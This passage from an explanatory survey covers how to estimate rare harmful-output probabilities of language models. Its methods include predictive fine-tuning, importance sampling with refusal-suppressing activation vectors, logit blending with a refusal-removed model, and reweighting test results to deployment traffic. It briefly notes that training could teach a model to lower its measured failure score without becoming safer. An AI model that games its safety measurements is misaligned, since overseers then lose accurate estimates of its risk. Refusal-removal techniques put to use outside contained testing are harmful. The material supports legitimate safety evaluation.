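If the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones, better statistics can't fix the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and fine-tune the model so that its results on the test better predict its results in the deployment. In a game where prompts try to extract a secret password, this cut the squared error of the forecast on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the WildChat prompts,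 a gentler version of the training that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs examples of the rare kinds of prompts, so it can't prepare a model for a trick nobody has thought of. It could also teach the model to lower its measured score without becoming safer, and the researchers recommend checking for this with measurements not used in the training.

### Measuring tiny failure probabilities directly

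All these forecasts start from a failure probability for each tested prompt, which is slow to estimate by ordinary sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues ran 313 plainly worded harmful requests 10,000 times each on five open models (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, ICML, 2026). Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. A team would need thousands of samples per request to estimate how likely these rare failures are.

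Importance sampling estimates a model's failure rate by sampling from an altered version that fails often, then correcting for the alteration. If the real model gives an answer x with probability P(x) and the altered model gives it with probability Q(x), each harmful answer from the altered model counts as P(x)/Q(x) of a failure. Suppose the only harmful answer has a probability of 0.01% under the real model and 50% under the altered one. In 1,000 runs, the altered model gives it about 500 times, and each counts as 0.0002 of a failure. That adds up to 0.1 failures in 1,000 runs, or 0.01%, which matches the real model's failure rate. The real model would probably produce no failures in 1,000 runs.

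Real models can give a huge number of harmful answers, and the estimate is precise only if the ratios P(x)/Q(x) don't vary too much. The altered model therefore has to fail often while staying close to the original. Angell and colleagues altered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations to make refusals less likely. They also blended the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switched to the original after the first few tokens. They used a tenth of the requests to search automatically for the combination of settings that should give the most precise estimates.

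The method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for two other kinds of misbehaviour (flattery and made-up facts), on 20 questions each.

The evidence is weaker for very small probabilities. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples and left out requests that had no failures in those samples. Some of their estimates, such as 5 × 10^(−12) for one request, are far too small for this check to confirm. If the real model has a way of failing that the altered model rarely shows, the estimate will usually be too low.

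In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) also use an altered model, but they extrapolate instead of reweighting. They take a small open model, Qwen3 4B, and a version of it altered to remove its tendency to refuse. At each token, they blend the two models' logits, the raw scores each model gives every possible next token. A blend of 0 is the altered model, and 1 is the original. They found that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches 1. If the blended model complies with a prompt 10% of the time at a blend of 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending the line gives an estimate of one in 100,000 for the original model.

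The researchers tested their method on HarmBench prompts that had no failures in 100 runs, asking which would fail at least once in 100,000. It separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs, and better than importance sampling. However, the score they used measures only whether a method ranks the prompts correctly, so estimates that were 100 times too high for every prompt would score as well as correct ones. Their version of importance sampling also drew from the fully altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to make it precise. The straight line was observed in one model and may not hold for others.

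Both methods require access to the model's internals or token probabilities, so most outside red teams can't use them. Schwarzer and Niekum also object that deliberately inducing many severe failures could itself be dangerous, even in a test. For a developer who can contain the altered model, the methods save enough work to make precise estimates practical for thousands of prompts.

Precise estimates for tested prompts don't necessarily hold for new prompts, even ones with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to cause failures. The failure probability often changed by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated failure probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the rewording that most increased it.

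They also used some of the reworded requests to forecast the highest failure probability among the rest, with good results. But they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, with 30% for the test and 70% for deployment. The chance that none of a request's 25 rewordings landed in the test is about one in 7,500, so practically every deployment prompt was a new wording of a request already in the test. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of tested requests. To check forecasts for new requests, they would have needed to keep all the wordings of each request on the same side of the split.

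### What a comparison or a clean result can prove

Developers often use failure rates to argue that one model is safer than another, but accurate counts alone don't justify that claim. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial, where two-year survival on a new drug can't be fairly compared with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. They argue that failure rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and must estimate them accurately. Meeting the first condition means stating what counts as a failure, which population of requests the rate describes, and what the attacker can do.

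The tested prompts can misrepresent that population. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published list of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, including ten about political activities on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had failure rates above 80%. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of those ten prompts. Seven were borderline and two harmless. A high failure rate on this list is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

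Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Suppose two models each fail half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's outputs correctly. For the first model, the judge catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless outputs, so it reports a failure rate of 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so it reports 46%. The second model looks much safer, although both fail equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model.

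Kaur asks the narrower question of how much a test result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a fix has halved a 1% failure rate. Seeing no failures in 520 fresh prompts is about 14 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the fix. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, and a single failure would be slightly stronger evidence for the higher rate. Kaur calculates that if the original rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, seeing no failures can't even double the odds that a fix has halved the rate.

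A skilled attacker can provide more evidence in fewer trials if the attacks succeed much more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. In Kaur's illustrative example, a red-team campaign makes an unsafe model fail 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, so a campaign without a failure is nine times as likely with the acceptable model. If the acceptable model failed 85% of the time instead, a campaign without a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely with that model. A team would need to test reference models to measure the real rates. Kaur also warns against counting each message in a campaign as a separate trial, because an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

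### Reweighting to real traffic

A team can correct for a test that has the wrong mix of prompts if it knows the mix in deployment. Suppose it tests 1,000 prompts once each. The test includes 800 attacks, with a failure rate of 12%, and 200 ordinary questions, with a failure rate of 2%. The pooled rate is 10%. If attacks make up only 1% of real traffic, the expected rate is 0.01 × 12% + 0.99 × 2%, or 2.1%. This is the same correction as in importance sampling, applied to prompts instead of answers. It weights each result by its kind's share of deployment traffic divided by that kind's share of the test.

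The corrected estimate is less precise because it depends almost entirely on the 200 ordinary questions, which produced only four failures. Its standard error is about one percentage point. The team also has to assume that, for each kind of prompt, the model fails as often on the tested prompts as on the ones users send. Rewording alone can change a failure probability by several powers of ten, so within a broad category such as "attacks", the failure rate on the team's prompts may be very different from the rate on users' prompts.

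Reweighting can't estimate the failure rate for a kind of prompt that the test never included, because there are no results to reweight and the formula would divide by zero. Importance sampling has the same limit, since the altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the real one can. If 1% of real traffic is in a language the team never tested, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2.1% (if those requests never fail) to 3.1% (if they always fail).

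A team can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the share of traffic its tests missed. It draws real requests at random and checks whether each belongs to a kind it has tested, which doesn't require running the model. If all 3,000 requests in a sample do, then with 95% confidence, untested kinds make up at most about 0.1% of that traffic and can add at most about 0.1 percentage points to the average failure rate. In a million requests, that could still mean 1,000 failures. The limit applies only to the traffic the team sampled, so it doesn't cover techniques that attackers invent after release.
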